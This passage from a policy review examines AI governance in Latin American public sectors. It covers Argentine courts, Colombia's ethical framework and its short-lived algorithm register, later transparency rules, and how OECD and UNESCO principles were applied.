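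Argentina had no national scheme for assessing the risks of AI in its courts. Micaela Mantegna proposed one that would weigh both how much interpretation a decision requires and how seriously it affects the person concerned. The Council of Europe had already published a charter in 2018 that sorted judicial uses of AI into four levels of caution. It encouraged better searches of case law, for example, but put profiling individuals in criminal cases at the most cautious level. Aguerre and Bustos Frati thought the charter was a useful map for Latin America, but not a definitive guide.

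Nobody had settled who would be responsible for errors either. The national reports agreed that a human must answer for each decision, but that does not determine whether the judge, the statistics office or the software's supplier is at fault when an anonymiser leaves a name in a published ruling. Corvalán suggested four places for an auditor: the councils that administer the courts, a separate external body, each branch of the courts, or the Supreme Court. A court that audits its own software has less reason to report a failure than an outside body does.

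Some of this evidence applies beyond the courts. In the CETyS study, Prometea and Fiscal Watson belonged to prosecutors, and Siarelis to a company regulator with judicial powers. Ministries also face shortages of trained staff and unclear responsibility for errors. But a slow judiciary does not show that the ministries were equally slow. A minister can give orders to a department, whereas judges are independent, and all five countries' governments had digitised faster than their courts.

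The study is much less useful as a guide to regulating private companies, because the bodies it examined were using or building software for themselves and none was inspecting a company's AI product. Its most relevant evidence is probably that the researchers failed to obtain Prometea's specifications, even though a public office ran the system. A regulator relying on goodwill would do no better with a private firm, so it would need a legal power to demand such documents.

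### AI in the courts since the study

Argentina's justice ministry announced a national programme for AI in the justice system in May 2024. Gagliardo (2024), a vice-president of the technology company Noventiq, called it a decisive step towards modernising the courts. The finding that Argentina had no national policy on AI in justice may therefore be out of date, although the announcement is weak evidence of what the programme has done.

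The programme did take part in a trial of generative AI. Poder Judicial de Mendoza's *Resultados Programa Piloto IA generativa* (2025) lists it as a participant, along with the Buenos Aires bar association, groups of judges, the legal publisher Thomson Reuters and CETyS. Alliances evidently still matter, even though ChatGPT lets judges use AI without them.

Courts in the region now also have guidance written for them. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 on a judge who had consulted ChatGPT for a judgment, and the country's judicial council issued guidelines later that year. In 2025, the Justice Studies Center of the Americas (CEJA) published *Inteligencia Artificial en los Poderes Judiciales*, which sets out guidelines for judiciaries across the continent.

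In April 2026, the Argentine policy institute CIPPEC published *IA en el sistema judicial* (2026), an agenda for the courts that includes clear leadership, minimum data standards, rules on anonymisation, risk levels for different uses, small trials that can be evaluated, and stronger technical skills. Bustos Frati and Gorgone had found most of these missing or incomplete five years earlier, so the national programme had probably not yet supplied them. In June, CIPPEC warned in *Gobernar la inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026) that courts risk ending up with scattered tools they have little ability to control if they let the technology on offer guide their choices instead of setting their own criteria.

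## The Colombian case study and the OECD and UNESCO frameworks

CIPPEC wanted Argentina's courts to set their own criteria for AI. Colombia had tried to do this for its whole public sector several years earlier with its Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which the government released for comment in 2020 and published in final form in October 2021. In the case study that CETyS financed, Muñoz and colleagues used the framework to discuss a wider problem in Latin America, where governments were signing up to international AI principles but most had no clear way to apply them.

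The problem had already harmed people in Brazil and Argentina. In Rio de Janeiro, a woman went to prison after a security camera system misidentified her as a fugitive. In the Argentine province of Salta, the government used names, addresses and other personal data without consent in a Microsoft platform meant to identify early pregnancies.

Muñoz and colleagues gave five causes for the gap between principles and practice:

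1. Nobody has agreed on what an ethical AI system is, so developers have no clear standard to meet.
2. Many systems are "black boxes", whose users can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. Uruguay's government, for example, relied on a private black box when it allocated police resources.
3. Policymakers generally know that ethics matters, while developers care more about innovation and growth. The distance is greater in Latin America because most of the systems it uses come from richer countries.
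4. The engineers who design AI have had little training in ethics.
5. Principles usually come without practical tools or any means of holding people to account.

A national framework can do more about the fifth cause than about the others. But Muñoz and colleagues cited a study by the Association for Computing Machinery that found no evidence that a code of ethics changed software developers' decisions. If that finding is right, Colombia's document could matter only through the procedures that came with it.

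### The framework and its register

The framework has nine principles: transparency and explanation, privacy, human control of decisions, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, the priority of children's rights, and social benefit. Each applies to data, algorithms and the practices of the people involved, so an agency that only buys a system also has duties.

Muñoz and colleagues counted eight tools for putting the principles into practice. *Efforts to develop a responsible, trustworthy and human-centric approach*, a chapter of the OECD's 2022 review with the development bank CAF, has a matrix that lists 14 tools and the principles each one serves. Some of the tools are specific tasks, such as cleaning data to reduce errors and prejudice, or assessing a system's effect on privacy. Others, such as "strengthen business ethics", give officials little specific guidance.

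The most concrete tool was a public register of algorithms, modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki. Agrosavia, a public agricultural research body, had a system that analysed farmers' soil data and sent them fertiliser recommendations. An entry for such a system would describe the project and its use of AI, name the ethical risks and the steps taken against them, explain how the agency avoided discrimination, and give a contact. Anyone could send in questions or concerns. Agencies faced no sanction for ignoring the principles, but Muñoz and colleagues expected publication to create a "positive competition" in which agencies would behave well to protect their reputations.

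Their claim that no other policy document in Latin America described concrete tools was too strong even in 2021. The OECD review reported that Uruguay's digital agency already had a questionnaire for assessing the impact of algorithms, and that Mexico had a guide that sorted federal AI systems into four levels of impact. At the highest level, a Mexican agency had to register the system, report its ethical risks, test it every quarter and publish results on its effectiveness every six months. On paper, this was more demanding than Colombia's register. But an outgoing government had written the guide, and by 2022 the reviewers could not tell whether the new government supported it.

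Guío's co-authors on the Colombian study, Tamayo and Muñoz, were also close to the policy. A reference list from Bogotá's health department, the Secretaría Distrital de Salud (2023), credits the framework's final text to Guío, Tamayo and two others. Muñoz had advised President Iván Duque on digital transformation and then headed DAPRE, the presidency's administrative department, which published the framework. The study lists all three only as researchers.

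### The case for collaborative governance

Muñoz and colleagues attributed the framework partly to how Colombia wrote it. The government drew up a first draft based on foreign examples, then discussed it with companies, universities, students, non-governmental organisations and international bodies. In one technical session, companies told regulators which tools might hinder innovation. In another, universities asked for AI courses to include ethics.

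They saw five advantages in this approach. Governments learn from companies that know the technology better, gain legitimacy in areas where acting alone might seem inappropriate, and can respond faster than ordinary regulation allows. Companies avoid spending research money on products that later rules would restrict, and customers may prefer products that respect ethical principles.

The last two advantages go to the companies, which helps explain why they would take part but not why the public should want them to. The first advantage is the most persuasive, but also the most dangerous. A regulator that depends on companies to explain a technology will probably also depend on them to estimate what a rule would cost, and they have good reason to estimate high. Muñoz and colleagues did not report what the companies asked for or what the government changed in response, so it is unclear from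 their account whether the sessions improved or weakened the draft.

The danger was limited at first because the framework was written for public bodies. It would grow with their next proposal, "policy prototyping", in which private companies would try out the framework in a controlled setting and the government would use the results to draft a private-sector version. They modelled this on an experiment by Open Loop, a programme that Facebook supported, and cited a report on it co-written by Facebook's Norberto Andrade. Such a trial can show which instructions companies find confusing, but it is a poor way to decide how strict the rules should be, because the companies being tested would help set the standard.

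Muñoz and colleagues did recognise a related problem, that some citizens have more time and resources than others to take part in joint policymaking, and they urged the government to look for those left out. They also conceded that most of the ethical principles in use in Latin America, including some of Colombia's own, were not "actionable", meaning that they came with no method for applying them. In their conclusion they called for "sturdier action" on regulation, which is slightly at odds with their case for doing without sanctions.

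### What happened to the register

DAPRE launched the register only in 2022, so the benefits that Muñoz and colleagues described in 2021 were predictions. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez (2023), in *Transparencia algorítmica y Estado Abierto en Colombia*, report that public bodies entered only six systems in more than a year. The entries were detailed, with information on costs, funding and the population each system served. In 2021, 233 public bodies had reported using AI or software that automates routine processes. Many of those bodies probably had no AI, but six is still far fewer than the 113 automated decision systems that researchers at the Universidad del Rosario found in the Colombian state from public sources alone.

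In early 2023, Gustavo Petro's government, which had taken office in August 2022, abolished the presidential office that supported the framework. The register went offline that May. A former DAPRE official told David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez that the government had not renewed its licence for Power BI, the Microsoft software that displayed the data.

The register therefore failed in two ways. First, agencies did not fill it, which suggests that reputation was too weak an incentive, and sanctions might have helped. Second, the website stopped running after the office behind it closed. Sanctions on agencies would not have prevented this, and the legal basis that a July 2022 decree gave the register did not prevent it either. None of the five causes that Muñoz and colleagues listed covers this second failure, which is much closer to what happened to Argentina's 2019 plan.

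Public pressure did work against BETTO, an algorithm that Colombia's family welfare institute used to rank organisations seeking childcare contracts. Local groups of "community mothers" protested from 2021 that it was excluding them unfairly. The institute stopped using it only in November 2023, after an internal audit raised doubts about its results. Reputation mattered, but the pressure came from people who were losing their contracts.

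The replacement for the register began with a lawsuit over CoronApp, the government's pandemic app. In 2020 a citizen, Juan Carlos Upegui, asked for the app's source code, and the national digital agency refused. Two courts sided with the agency. In *Sentencia T-067 de 2025*, the Corte Constitucional criticised the lower courts for accepting the refusal without properly weighing it, treated algorithmic transparency as part of the right to public information, and ordered the state to issue minimum standards within six months.

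These came in *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025), issued by the Procuraduría General de la Nación (the inspector general, who disciplines public officials) and the Defensoría del Pueblo (the national ombudsman). Every public body must now describe its AI and automated decision systems on its own website and update the information each year. The basic entry covers nine points, including the system's purpose, its developer, the data it uses and how to object to a decision. It includes less about ethics than the old register did, which may make it easier to complete.

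If a system has a more sensitive use, such as allocating benefits, predicting crime or fraud, profiling people, inferring emotions or diagnosing disease, the body must also analyse its impact before putting it to use and publish the main findings. All bodies must answer an annual survey, with results due each March from 2026. At least one body has begun to comply. The Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration* links to a declaration that Colombia's agency for territorial renewal posted in March 2026.

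The new rules are stronger mainly because they rest on a constitutional right and the 2014 transparency law, and because permanent institutions outside the presidency oversee them. However, the nine points of the basic entry do not include costs, which Colombia's abandoned register did. Gutiérrez (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados*, examined 83 public registers of algorithms around the world and found little information in them on costs, procurement, audits, results or effects.

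Procurement matters because a supplier often holds the information that a public body needs to publish. Colombia's purchasing agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, examined AI procurement in its July 2026 *Diagnostico sobre la Contratacion Publica de Soluciones Tecnologicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial*. The *Diagnostico* describes the implementation of the country's AI policies as still at an early stage and finds that the region relies mostly on soft law. It points to an audit guide from Ecuador's competition authority, which starts with an inventory of the authority's AI tools and ends with named people responsible for improvements by set dates. Other public bodies could write the guide's criteria into their tenders so that they buy only systems they can audit. This would address the black-box problem more directly than another statement of principles.

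### The OECD principles and the 2022 review

Five of the six countries with early AI strategies had adhered to the OECD AI Principles by 2022. Uruguay had not, but it had nine principles of its own. An adhering government accepts five principles: AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, be transparent, work safely, and have someone accountable for it. The government also accepts five recommendations on investment, digital infrastructure, policy, skills and international cooperation. Adherence does not oblige it to pass a law, set aside money or put anyone in charge.

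The OECD reviewers thought such a commitment was probably necessary for trustworthy AI but might not be sufficient. Seven of the 11 countries that replied to a survey of digital government agencies said a lack of guidance on the ethical use of data was a strong or moderate barrier to their work. Some of the seven had adhered to the OECD principles, written their own or done both. Although the survey asked about data rather than AI, it supports what Muñoz and colleagues had argued a year earlier.

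CAF, which produced the review with the OECD, had also paid for the consultants who helped DAPRE with Colombia's framework. The two works are therefore not fully independent, and the review's description of the framework as a good example for the region should carry less weight than its survey.

In a separate OECD chapter, *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, the reviewers checked whether each strategy had the elements that help a government carry it out. All the strategies they could read had objectives and specific actions. The table shows their other findings.

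| Country | Adhered to OECD principles by 2022 | Own AI principles by 2022 | Strategy elements beyond objectives and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | No | Measurable goals, responsible bodies, some time frames |
| Brazil | Yes | Promised | None |
| Chile | Yes | Draft | Measurable goals, responsible bodies, some time frames |
| Colombia | Yes | Yes | Measurable goals, responsible bodies, time frames, funding, monitoring |
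| Mexico | Yes | Yes | Strategy not available for review |
| Uruguay | No | Yes | Some measurable goals |

These elements did not predict outcomes well. Argentina's plan did better than Uruguay's on this list, but it lapsed, while Uruguay's agency reported carrying out most of its strategy. Colombia had every element, and its next government still let the register disappear. The OECD reviewers had warned that the elements did not guarantee success. Their list also leaves out whether the responsible body would still exist after an election. In these cases, that seems to have mattered more than whether the document named a responsible body.

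Like Scrollini and colleagues, the reviewers found no common approach to AI in the region, although its digital government agencies already cooperated through a network founded in 2003. They thought a joint strategy would help countries share skills and buy technology more cheaply, which is plausible, particularly for smaller states.

### UNESCO and other international standards

All six countries belong to UNESCO, whose members adopted its Recommendation together, so their support for it is almost no help in telling them apart. The readiness assessments of individual countries are more informative. Chile completed one in 2023 and drew on it when it updated its AI policy the following year. Mexico's appeared in 2024, the same year Aguerre carried out Uruguay's.

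The CETyS courts study assessed international alignment more broadly, with indicators covering the OECD principles, European data protection rules, Convention 108 and digital trade agreements. This was sensible because a country can meet one standard and not another. When the study appeared, Uruguay had not adhered to the OECD principles, but it had joined Convention 108, a binding treaty, and the European Union had recognised its data protection as adequate. Colombia had adhered to the OECD principles but had not joined the convention. A comparison based only on AI principles would rank Colombia higher, although Uruguay had accepted stronger legal obligations on the personal data that many AI systems use.

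Trade agreements add a different kind of pressure. Chile signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with New Zealand and Singapore in 2020, and the parties agreed to try to promote ethical frameworks for AI. Such agreements also encourage cross-border data flows, so closer alignment with trading partners can have the drawback of leaving a government less free to restrict foreign technology.

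Muñoz and colleagues agree with the OECD reviewers that principles need procedures and institutions behind them. UNESCO seems to hold a similar view, since it offers governments an assessment alongside its Recommendation. They differ more in the questions they asked. The OECD reviewers compared countries with the OECD's own principles, and UNESCO's assessments measure how prepared a country is to apply its Recommendation. Muñoz and colleagues also largely took the international principles for granted and asked how to put them into practice. Aguerre and Bustos Frati instead began by asking what each state wanted from AI.

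The OECD reviewers noticed that Colombia singled out children's rights, Chile included the environment, and Mexico stressed measuring a system's impact. They treated these choices as local versions of the OECD's first principle, on well-being and sustainable development. In a study of state preferences, these choices would be among the most interesting findings, and the next step would be to find out who asked for them and whether any agency acted differently as a result.
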